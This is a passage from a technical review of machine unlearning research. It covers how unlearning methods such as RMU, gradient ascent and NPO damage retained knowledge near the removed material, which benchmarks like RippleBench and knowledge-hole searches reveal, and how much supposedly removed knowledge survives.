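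Random labelling fits the theory less well. It lost 11 points on the retained couches and none on the test couches, although the fine-tuning result predicts the reverse. That result describes training run to its limit, and 20 passes through the data may have been too few to reach it. The theory does not cover Influence Unlearning, so that method's failure is consistent with the mechanism but does not confirm it.

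Dolgova and Stich also grouped the images by the cosine similarity between their representations and the average representation of the deleted couches. In each group, they measured how far accuracy and the probability given to the correct class fell below the retrained network's. For the established methods, the deviations were largest in the most similar groups, among both retained and test images. The grouping does not use class labels, so it can also reveal damage to other classes that look like couches. A version that takes less compute needs no retrained network. It applies one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the original network and measures which groups lose accuracy.

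The size of the losses depends partly on tuning. For each method, Dolgova and Stich looked for settings that kept accuracy above 90% on all retained images and above 70% on the retained images of the affected class. Among these, they chose the setting with the lowest accuracy on the deleted images. This rule favors settings that forget more, even if accuracy on the retained couch images drops to nearly 70%. Gentler settings would probably have caused fewer errors on those images but also forgotten less.

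Gradient ascent showed the same pattern when the experiment was repeated on oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks. Accuracy on the retained half of each class fell by between 28 and 43 points, while accuracy on all retained images stayed between 95.5% and 97.9%. The results of Influence Unlearning varied widely between classes. On roads it caused almost no forgetting and little damage, but on oak trees it left a network that recognised none of the retained images.

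Deleting 90% of the couches increased the contrast. Influence Unlearning had an Average Gap of 2.9, close to the best score of 2.7, but recognised only 17.6% of the 50 remaining couches, compared with 98.8% for the retrained network. A small vision transformer gave a similar result on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. After Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the nines by random labelling, the transformer classified 99.6% of all retained images correctly but only 36.3% of the remaining nines. The retrained transformer classified all the remaining nines correctly.

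### Better labels for the deleted images

Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to the labels that unlearning assigns to the deleted images. A network retrained without those images still classifies about half of the deleted couch images as couches, because it has learned from the remaining couch images. Random labels conflict with these predictions, so training on them also damages predictions on similar images. The ideal labels would be the retrained network's predictions, but obtaining them requires retraining.

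Local teacher distillation approximates a retrained network's predictions for the deleted images. It finds the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones and trains a small network, the teacher, on those 1,000 images with their true labels. The teacher was not trained on the deleted couch images, so its predictions for them should resemble the retrained network's. The teacher labelled 47.9% of them as couches, against 47.4% for the retrained network. The original network then trains on the retained images with their true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

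It brought accuracy on the retained couches to within about 2 points of the reference. Accuracy was still 6.6 points below the reference on the test couches and 6 points above it on the deleted ones. Dolgova and Stich also tried a teacher trained on 1,000 random retained images, which recognised almost none of the deleted couches. The unlearned network still scored 97.6% on the retained couches, but its score on the test couches dropped from 43.0% to 37.6%. This agrees with the fine-tuning result, since bad labels on the deleted images lowered accuracy on the test couches but not on the retained ones. But the evidence is thin, because scores on the test couches varied by about 4 to 6 points from run to run.

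The method left larger errors in harder cases. After 90% of the couches were deleted, the model recognised 75.6% of the remaining ones, 23 points below the reference. The method had the lowest Average Gap on all five additional classes, but on apples and roads another method came closer to the reference within the affected class. It also relies on the deleted images being similar, because it searches for neighbours of their average. For a varied forget set, Dolgova and Stich suggest using separate neighbourhoods or several teachers, but they tested neither.

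### Retain-forget entanglement

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, study the same problem without the retrained reference. They use "entanglement" to mean a close tie between some retained examples and the forget set, through shared features or similar meaning. They divide the retain set into an adjacent part, which has such ties, and a remote part, and report accuracy on each.

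In the main experiment, a network sorts the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, and the forget set is the aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish are the adjacent set, and the remaining 95 classes are the remote set. DELETE, an unlearning method published in 2025, cut training accuracy on the forget set to zero and kept it at 98.4% on the remote set. On the adjacent set, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.6%. Average accuracy over all 99 retained classes was still 94.5%.

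Some of this damage comes from the unlearning goal. Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, so the network must stop labeling aquarium fish as "fish" while still using that label for rays and sharks. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still label many of them as fish, so aiming for zero accuracy makes the conflict with the other fish worse than necessary.

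A language experiment is less open to this objection because the unlearning corrected an actual mistake. Cheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on data that labelled every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, including the toxic ones. The forget set contained the mislabelled toxic sentences, and the adjacent set contained the harmless sentences about the same people. SalUn cut the share of toxic sentences that the classifier still called normal from 85.1% to 13.7%. But the classifier also began to treat mentions of the group as toxic, so its accuracy on the harmless sentences fell from 97.8% to 60.8%, while its accuracy on all other sentences fell from 92.3% to 85.3%.

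Cheng and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set constant. The second restores the adjacent set, using only weight changes that should leave the other two losses as they are. In an early version of the second stage, the average loss again hid a failure. It stayed constant on the forgotten fish, but the network began to recognise some of them because the loss fell almost to zero on some images and rose on others. Cheng and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of losses. The final network recognised about 19% of the forgotten training images without the penalty and none with it. With the penalty, accuracy on the adjacent training images was 98.2%.

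The second stage needs a list of the adjacent examples. Here the class labels supplied one, but often no such labels exist. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cosine similarity between the network's own representations to build a test set of vulnerable images.

### How far the account extends to language models

The proofs cover linear models, in which each example's vector is fixed and only the weights change. In a deep network, unlearning also changes the vectors. The main experiments use small image classifiers and forget sets drawn from a single class. Language models differ in all these ways, but several recent studies have looked for the same pattern in them.

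Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran the most direct test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, varying how much the representations of biology overlapped with those of everything else. To reduce the overlap, they let biology articles update only a small reserved set of weights during a share of the training steps that ranged from none to all. They then removed biology from every model using the same data and the same three methods.

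At an equal level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on the retained topics as the least entangled models, under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while fine-tuning on retained text, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. Earlier studies had changed the data or the unlearning method, so this is better evidence that entanglement causes damage, although the altered training may also have changed other properties of the models. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the topics nearest to biology, weighted gradient ascent showed the same fourfold difference. Under RMU, the damage to these topics did not clearly increase with entanglement, perhaps because RMU did so little damage to these small models. The experiment therefore provides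 little evidence about RMU's effect on close neighbours, which is the case most like the virology loss.

In larger models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites Dolgova and Stich's prediction and finds the same trend in language-model answers: the closer a retained question is to the forget set in the model's representations, the more the answer deteriorates. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in the probability of the correct answer between the retained facts most similar to the removed ones and those least similar. Xu and colleagues also found that the distances changed by 1.1% on average during unlearning and that the order of the examples stayed almost the same, so fixed vectors may be a reasonable approximation, at least for their method.

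Their remedy is to sample the nearest retained examples more often during training. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The original model scored 87.6, so the extra sampling recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Choosing the neighbours is also difficult, and *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) finds that relying on any single set works less well than using a varied range.

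Distance also explains only part of the damage. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) removed 100 sets of Wikipedia passages from two language models and tried to predict the damage beforehand from properties of the text. The distance between the average embeddings of the removed and tested passages was the strongest single predictor, though some damage reached unrelated topics. In a check on the Llama model, predictions of the damage from gradient ascent had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual damage when they used only measures of the two average embeddings, compared with 0.54 when they used all 80 features. The embeddings came from a separate model, so they may miss similarities that exist only inside the model being unlearned.

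Questions about different subjects can still be close together inside a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how forgotten knowledge returns after further training, compared questions that share a topic with the forget set and questions that share only its sentence structure. The questions that shared only sentence structure had representations and gradients more similar to those of the forget set. If collateral damage follows the same pattern, a test made up of related topics could miss harm to unrelated questions with similar sentence structure.

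Another problem is that a large and varied forget set can span much of the representation space, because each independent direction in the deleted examples enlarges the span. Thousands of biology papers could do this, and then many retained examples would have a large projection onto the span, whatever their subject.

Where the damage falls also depends on the method. In gradient ascent on a linear model, the deleted example fixes the direction in which the weights move. In representation misdirection, the developer chooses the direction in which to push the activations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond forgetting* that this choice has effects far from the removed topic. They removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B using a positive-sentiment direction instead of RMU's random one. The share of negative film reviews that the model labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%,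 compared with 77.1% with a random direction. MMLU accuracy was 54.8% with the sentiment direction and 55.8% with the random one. Film reviews are unrelated to pathogens or hacking, so tests limited to closely related topics would have missed this loss.

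## What finer tests find in unlearned language models

Two studies looked for collateral losses that overall MMLU accuracy can hide. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, wrote questions about thousands of topics at measured distances from the removed knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer. Both found losses that standard benchmarks barely register, but neither measured how often those losses would affect ordinary users.

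### Accuracy by distance

Rinberg and colleagues start from the accuracy that a model loses on one concept, which they call the knowledge-delta:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the unlearned one, and U is the share of questions about concept c that a model answers correctly. They then average this loss over all the concepts at distance x from the removed topic t:

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over every c with d(t, c) = x

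The function d measures how far apart two concepts are in meaning. Plotting R(x) against x gives a ripple curve. The curve should be high near the removed topic and low far from it, but Rinberg and colleagues leave open how quickly it should fall. They compare the unlearned model with the original model rather than a retrained reference, so the curve alone cannot show how much of the loss near the removed topic is collateral.

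The benchmark covers the biology part of WMDP. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, first named the topic of each of 1,273 WMDP questions. A question about the production of anthrax toxin, for example, became *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 distinct seed topics. For each seed, a search index of English Wikipedia listed the 1,000 articles closest in meaning, and an article's rank in the list served as its distance from the seed. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and used them to write five questions with four answer options each. The original and unlearned models answered these questions.

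The resulting set has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. Each distance has about 2,700 questions, whereas all of MMLU has 166 on virology. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include those on influenza A and H3N2. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia come between ranks 10 and 50, rhinoviruses between 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing between 250 and 500. Articles beyond rank 500, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB, have nothing to do with influenza.

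Rinberg and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight unlearned versions of it that other researchers had released, each made with a different method. All eight lost accuracy on the topics closest to the target. The loss shrank with distance, but some was still visible beyond rank 50. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, caused the largest losses. Both cut accuracy at distance 1 by more than 25%, and they also did more damage than the other methods far from the target. Representation rerouting and PB&J, two methods that work on activations, did less damage both near the target and far from it.

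The curves also depend on when training stops. Across eight checkpoints saved during training, accuracy fell steadily with RMU. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy fell sharply and then partly recovered. Gradient difference produced a similar pattern. ELM's curves were nearly identical on three other models (Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B), which suggests that their shape depends more on the method than on the base model.

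The paper's abstract reports that all eight methods caused non-trivial losses at increasing distances, but this conflicts with an appendix, which reports that representation rerouting and PB&J kept accuracy near the baseline on distant topics, even late in training. The claim of far-reaching damage is well supported for TAR and gradient difference, but not for all eight methods.

The benchmark may also exaggerate damage far from the removed topics. The models had unlearned all of WMDP's biology at once, but the benchmark measures an article's distance from each seed separately. An article on viral pneumonia might be 20th on one seed's list and 600th on another's, and its loss counts at both distances. The benchmark counts the average question nearly eight times. Losses close to one removed topic can therefore increase the damage measured at large distances. Counting each article only at its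 smallest distance would prevent this. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but kept the duplicates for simplicity.

An article's rank is a rough measure of its distance from a topic. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th closest may still be closely related, while the 50th closest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be unrelated. Names with several meanings also cause errors. For example, the article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album.

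Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to check each step. When one article was among the ten closest to a topic and the other was far down the list, workers agreed with the ranking in 85% to 97% of cases. When both were distant, they did no better than chance, so the ranking is meaningful only in broad bands of distance. On the biology questions, workers scored 75.8% with the extracted facts and 47.6% without them, and neither score changed much with distance. They saw only questions that a language model had classed as easy, because many of the others were too specialised for them.

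### The gap between WMDP and its neighbours

RippleBench also gave evidence that unlearned models keep some of the capability that unlearning was meant to remove. Models that did badly on the original WMDP questions did much better on the generated questions about topics at distance 1. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning often suppresses particular examples rather than the concepts behind them.

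Whether this is a failure depends on the neighbour. The article closest to the seed "2001 anthrax attacks" is about anthrax weaponization, which a developer would want the model to forget. The article closest to "horizontal gene transfer" is about homologous recombination, a standard topic in genetics courses that the model should still know. The average at distance 1 includes both kinds of neighbour.

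The size of the gap is also uncertain. The gap shrinks substantially when plotted against cosine distance instead of rank. Rinberg and colleagues explain that rank exaggerates small differences between very similar articles. Another likely reason is that the first article on a list is sometimes not very similar to the seed, as with the Agent Orange album. Grouping articles by cosine distance separates these cases from the true near neighbours.

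The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. If the generated questions are easier than the WMDP questions, models will score higher on them even if they have forgotten both topics equally. Rinberg and colleagues cite the crowd study as evidence that the gap is not an artefact, because question quality did not decline with distance, but that study compared generated questions only with each other, not with the WMDP questions. A fairer comparison would use generated questions for both topics, and the benchmark has 2,466 about the seed topics.

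Guessing can also distort these scores, because the correct answer to the generated questions is C in 44.1% of cases and B in 37.6%. A damaged model that always picks C would score 44.1% without any knowledge of the subject. This matters less when comparing two models on the same questions, but the neighbour gap compares scores on different questions. Some of the gap is probably real, but these data do not show how much.

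### Damage to nearby and distant text

Perplexity can be measured without multiple-choice questions. It rises as a model gives the actual words of a text lower probability. Su and colleagues measured it in their experiment with 100 sets of Wikipedia passages. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.0 times its original value on the removed passages, 3.5 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.3 times on passages about other subjects. Accuracy on questions written from the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

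The average perplexities ranked in the same order for both models and all three unlearning methods. But gradient ascent lowered accuracy almost as much on unrelated subjects as on the subject of the removed passages, so much of its damage was diffuse. It was run without a retain-set loss to limit that damage. The other two methods did far less damage, raising perplexity on the removed passages by 5% to 65%.

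RMU's damage was much more concentrated. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared hazardous text, benign text from the same fields, and general Wikipedia text. RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity about ten-thousandfold on the hazardous text and about a hundredfold on the benign text, but did not change it on the general text, so a test using only general text would have missed the damage.

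Ataee and Triantafillou also looked inside the model. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which shows how strongly the model's predictions on those texts depend on that weight. If F lists these values before unlearning and F′ lists them afterwards, the relative change is

‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

After RMU, the measured change was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on benign text from the same fields, and 0.24% on general text. A variant called Adaptive RMU gave 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%. Both methods therefore changed the model about as much on benign text from the same fields as on hazardous text. Ataee and Triantafillou class RMU as "partially localized" because it changed the model more on hazardous text than on the related benign text, and Adaptive RMU as "collateral dominant" because it did the reverse. However, the margins of error on the figures for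 related benign text are more than a percentage point, so the data do not clearly separate the two methods.

### Knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues call a prompt a knowledge hole if it is a valid, well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. The information needed to answer it must also be absent from the forget set, since unlearning was meant to remove what that set contains.

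Ko and colleagues first looked for such prompts near the removed material. A language model picked out key terms from each text in the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. In the example they gave the model, instructions for a pipe bomb lead to questions about plumbing and potassium nitrate in agriculture. For RMU, the model wrote 1,000 questions from 200 biology texts. Another model then discarded invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, which left 105.

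This filter makes the test lenient. The biology texts are scientific papers, which contain much ordinary science. If the unlearned model can no longer answer a harmless question and one of those papers covers the answer, the failure does not count as a hole.

To find failures elsewhere, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. They trained Llama-2-7B to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model scored each question q and the unlearned model's response r:

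J(q, r) = V(q) × [10·G(r) + (1 − G(r))·c(q, r)]

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the response is gibberish and 0 otherwise. The last term, c, runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse responses. A valid question that produced gibberish therefore scored 10 points, and an invalid question scored 0.

A model trained on this score alone might find one successful question and keep repeating it. The full reward was therefore

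J + λ₁N₁ + λ₂N₂ + λ₃H − βD

where N₁ and N₂ reward questions that are new in wording and in meaning, H rewards randomness in the question-writer's output, and D penalises it for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The λ's and β set the weight of each term.

Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 at any time during this training. RMU had 1,627 such questions. Filtering for validity and overlap with the forget set reduced them to 359, and removing near-duplicates and further selecting for diversity left 75.

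### What the prompts revealed

Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B and three other methods, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, on Mistral-7B. For those three, the task was to remove 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on retained text and on irrelevant replies to harmful requests. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the retain set. NPOGD treats the harmful answers as rejected examples in preference training and also trains on retained text.

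A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many prompts received the lowest rating after unlearning, and how the models did on two standard benchmarks before and after.

| Method | Adjacent prompts rated 1 | Searched prompts rated 1 | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
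| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

The original models never received the lowest rating on the adjacent prompts, and received it on at most 1% of the searched ones. The RMU model lost only 1.1 points on MMLU but gave useless answers to 48 of the 105 adjacent prompts. When asked how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry, it produced a string of disconnected words.

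The RMU model failed on 74 of 75 prompts (98.7%), but Ko and colleagues had chosen those prompts because the model failed on them. The figure therefore does not estimate how often the model fails on harmless questions in general, which would require a new sample chosen without looking at its answers. The adjacent prompts come closer, since the language model wrote them from the forget set alone, but they represent questions about terms in the forget set, not the questions users usually ask.

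The search can find severe failures in a model whether they are rare or common, so the searched prompts reveal little about the extent of the damage. Earlier in LLMU's training, at step 600, only 0.6% of the answers to adjacent prompts received the lowest rating, yet the search still found prompts on which the model averaged 1.27 out of 10. By step 740, that share had risen to 38.5%, but the average on searched prompts had barely changed, at 1.13.

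At step 600 of the same run, the model still gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 requests (4%) in the forget set. Ko and colleagues trained LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD until that figure reached zero. With LLMU, nearly all the damage to adjacent knowledge came between steps 600 and 740, while training removed the last two harmful answers.

The search's reward depended only on the unlearned model's response, so the search did not fully enforce the second condition, that the original model must answer well. The original model averaged 7.7 on the prompts found for RMU, so most of them probably meet this condition. It averaged between 5.9 and 6.2 on the prompts found for the other three methods, and some of those may be questions it never answered well.

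The methods failed in different ways. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". The NPOGD model's answers often broke down into repetitions of "1." The LLMU model was more likely to give a readable answer to a different question, as one would expect from training on irrelevant replies. When asked how to keep teeth healthy, it replied with a remark about eating raw fish.

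The failures the search found also differed in subject. For RMU, most were on prompts about viruses, vaccines and related research, which are close to the removed material. For the other three methods, the search found failures on cooking, history, entertainment and folklore. This matches the perplexity results, in which RMU caused local damage and gradient ascent caused widespread damage.

MMLU missed these failures partly because of dilution and perhaps partly because of its format. On MMLU, a model only needs to choose a letter, whereas Ko and colleagues asked for full answers. They suggest that multiple-choice tests may overestimate how much knowledge a model has kept. MT-Bench does require full answers, but it detected the diffuse damage much better than the local damage. LLMU's score fell by 1.6 points out of 10, while RMU's fell by only 0.3.

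The severity of the damage also depends on how the model is trained. Ko and colleagues' main experiments trained small matrices added to the network, a technique called LoRA. When they ran LLMU on all the weights with three random seeds, about 24% of adjacent prompts received the lowest rating instead of 38.5%. The average rating fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. Three judge models gave similar results.

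### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of training the LLMU model on the prompts it failed. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the adjacent and searched prompts. Afterwards, none of the adjacent prompts received the lowest rating, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests in the forget set. A new search also found more failures, and 65.5% of the prompts it found received the lowest rating.

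The second repair trained the model to match the original model's outputs on the same prompts. This fixed more of the capability losses, and only 15.0% of the prompts found by a new search received the lowest rating. But it also undid most of the unlearning. The model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the requests, even though the repair used only harmless prompts.

They then tried prevention by repeating the unlearning on the original model with a different retain set, made up of 600 searched prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 of the 817 questions used before. This kept harmful answers at zero. The share of adjacent prompts with the lowest rating fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, but a new search was almost as successful as the first. Even on the 600 searched prompts in the retain set, the average rating rose only from 1.1 to 2.2.

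Repeating the cycle did not help. The share of adjacent failures rose to 65.2% in the second round and fell to 27.6% in the third. In both rounds, more than 90% of the newly searched prompts received the lowest rating. The swings in adjacent failures are better evidence than the search results that protecting one set of prompts can move the damage elsewhere. The search finds failures even in lightly damaged models, so its high failure rates do not show that the total number of holes stayed the same.

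### Requests with the same form as the removed answers

A harmless request can resemble the removed material in form rather than topic. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that take images as well as text. The researchers stripped the harmful content from unsafe answers in the forget set, leaving a skeleton such as a numbered procedure or the phrase "fill A with B". A language model then reused these skeletons in requests on subjects such as cooking and gardening, producing 800 harmless prompts. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that questions with the same sentence structure can be closer inside a model than questions on the same topic.

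You et al. removed 6,128 unsafe examples from two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the table, "harmful" is the share of unsafe requests that the model answered, and MM-Vet is a standard test of image understanding. "Probe" is the average rating, out of 10, of the model's answers to the 800 harmless prompts.

| Method | LLaVA harmful | LLaVA MM-Vet | LLaVA probe | Qwen harmful | Qwen MM-Vet | Qwen probe |
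|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 | 17.0% | 47.3 | 7.19 |
| KL-Min | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.85 | 24.8% | 53.1 | 7.13 |
| PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 3.96 | 5.6% | 56.9 | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 1.47 | 0.0% | 44.3 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0.0% | 25.4 | 7.07 | 80.3% | 54.0 | 7.16 |

KL-Min is gradient ascent with two terms that protect the retain set, and PO trains the model to reply to unsafe requests with versions of "I don't know". LLaVA did slightly better on MM-Vet after RMU than before, but its answers to the harmless prompts were nearly useless. PO made both models refuse about 30% of the harmless prompts. A fifth method, Negative Preference Optimization, reduced both models' scores to zero on all three standard benchmarks.

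You et al. call knowledge holes a systematic consequence of existing methods, but the table supports a narrower claim that, among the established methods, those that greatly reduced harmful answers also severely damaged answers to the harmless prompts. KL-Min did no noticeable damage to Qwen, but it also failed to unlearn anything. The standard tests did detect some damage. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, LLaVA's score fell from 39.6 to 31.7 after RMU and to 29.1 after PO.

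SPAR, You and colleagues' own method, finds the strongest patterns in the activations of a reference model trained on the retain set, which they take to represent general language structure. It filters these patterns out before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning does not penalise them. It also trains the model on the unsafe answers with the content words masked and the image blanked out, so that the model keeps the structure without the content.

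On LLaVA, SPAR removed all the harmful answers and kept nearly all the quality on harmless prompts, but this result depends on the weight given to the retain set. Cutting that weight to a third lowered the average rating on harmless prompts to 3.24, and tripling it led the model to give harmful answers to 66.7% of unsafe requests.

On Qwen, SPAR raised the rate of harmful answers from 17.0% to 80.3%. You et al. suggest that Qwen's smaller activation vectors do not separate structure from content clearly enough, and that SPAR misclassified the model's refusals as general language structure and protected them. The second explanation is puzzling, because protecting refusals should not make a model refuse less. Turning off the filter reduced harmful answers to 18.7%, still far above plain RMU's 0.0%, so the training on masked answers may also undo some of the forgetting.

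### Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers also remove concepts such as a celebrity's face or an artist's style from image generators, and this damages related concepts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) traces much of the harm to visual structure that the target shares with other concepts. Existing methods of the type the paper studies remove everything along the target's direction in the model's internal representation, including the shared part. The paper's method adjusts this direction using a small set of concepts to keep, and a single parameter sets the balance between erasing and preserving. In tests on characters, styles and celebrities, it preserved other concepts better than earlier methods while erasing the target about as well.

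Some methods try to limit the damage by changing only the part of the picture where the target appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this approach protects the background but can still weaken similar categories, a problem it calls the "concept neighborhood gap".

As in the multimodal study, erasure can affect concepts that aren't close in meaning to the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that when developers define the target with reference images, the model may also lose unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. It adds that most concept-erasure benchmarks focus on how thoroughly the target was removed and do little to test similar but distinct concepts.

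## What survives behind a low forget score

In the earlier calculation for Zephyr-7B after CUT, a score of about 29% on WMDP's biology questions was compatible with a tenth of that knowledge surviving intact. To find the exact share, suppose the model answers a fraction q of the questions as well as before and guesses on the others. Then

65.5q + 25(1 − q) = 29.3

which gives q = 4.3/40.5, or 10.6%. That is about 161 of the 1,520 questions.

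This is only a possibility, because the calculation assumes that the model fully kept or fully lost each question, that the kept questions were no easier than the rest, and that accuracy on the lost ones is exactly 25%. If the model scored only 22% on the lost questions, the kept share would rise to about 17%. The damage may instead be even, leaving the model slightly better than chance on every question. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error for guessing on 1,520 questions is only 1.1 points.

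### Questions that need no biology

The extra 4.3 points may not reflect any knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they showed three language models the four answer options without the question, the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions in their version, which the researchers class as shortcut questions. They class the other 868 as robust. If Zephyr-7B's test had the same mix, the model could reach 29.3% by guessing at random on the robust questions and scoring 38.5% on the shortcut ones.

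O'Brien and colleagues used this split to judge data filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents that matched a list of hazardous biology terms. The weaker filter used a classifier late in training to keep some of the matching documents.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
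| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The stronger filter looks better on the full set only because of the shortcut questions. On the robust questions, the two filters are about equal, and both removed roughly half of the model's above-chance accuracy. Models can answer the shortcut questions without the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge still helps, since filtering lowered accuracy on these questions by 17 to 24 points.

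The filtered models also give a rough idea of what a retrained reference would score. They were trained on little of the hazardous material and still answered about 40% of all the questions correctly. The filter probably missed some relevant documents, and another model would score differently, but the result supports the suspicion that 25% is too low a target. Zephyr-7B may therefore have lost too much biology knowledge on average while keeping some of the hazardous part.

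The format of the questions can change which method looks best. In a cloze test, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together, and takes the most probable one. On the 1,076 questions that suit this format, the filtered models scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions.

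To measure collateral loss, O'Brien and colleagues scored 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, on which they saw no apparent net loss, separately from high-school and college biology. Neither group includes medical genetics or virology, the subject that CUT damaged most. The researchers left both out of the biology group because they overlap with WMDP.

### Facts that the test questions miss

A model can also keep facts that no test question covers. MUSE uses only 100 questions to test knowledge of the removed text. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the text those questions cover and used a system called LUCID to build a much larger set of questions.

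LUCID first converts the text into three-part facts, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It then drops every fact that occurs in the retain set, which the model is supposed to keep. A language model writes roughly four questions on each remaining fact, using the original passage as context. This produced 69,609 questions on the removed news articles and 111,855 on the Harry Potter books.

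Jiang and colleagues estimate that MUSE's questions cover 0.78% of the facts in the removed news articles and 7.11% of those in the books. Even these figures overstate coverage, because a fact counts as covered if the two things it connects both appear in MUSE's questions. By that rule, 100 questions cover 2,922 facts about Harry Potter, only 473 of which are absent from the retain set.

Jiang and colleagues then tested several unlearned models. They counted an answer as an exact match if it contained the whole reference answer. The table shows exact matches after unlearning as a percentage of those before, calculated from their counts. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is the preference training used in NPOGD. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the removed text and subtracts the resulting change in the weights.

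| Method | News, MUSE | News, LUCID | Books, MUSE | Books, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty | 55% | 79% | 24% | 74% |
| NPO with a retain-set penalty | 58% | 81% | 16% | 73% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 82% | 95% | 0% | 30% |
| Task vector | 100% | 104% | 100% | 99% |

For the first three methods, LUCID's larger question set revealed far more surviving knowledge than MUSE's. After NPO with training on the retain set, the model gave no exact matches on MUSE's questions about the books, but 1,435 on LUCID's. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID found hundreds of times as many surviving facts as MUSE, but it also has hundreds of times as many questions, so the percentages are a fairer comparison.

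These figures are still uncertain. MUSE's columns start from only 33 exact matches for news and 25 for books. In a manual check, 76% of the facts LUCID extracted from news and 61% of those from books were accurate. The original model gave exact matches on only 7% of LUCID's news questions, compared with 33% of MUSE's, so the two sets differ in more than size. Jiang and colleagues give no results for the retrained reference model, which would get some of these questions right by guessing or from general knowledge.

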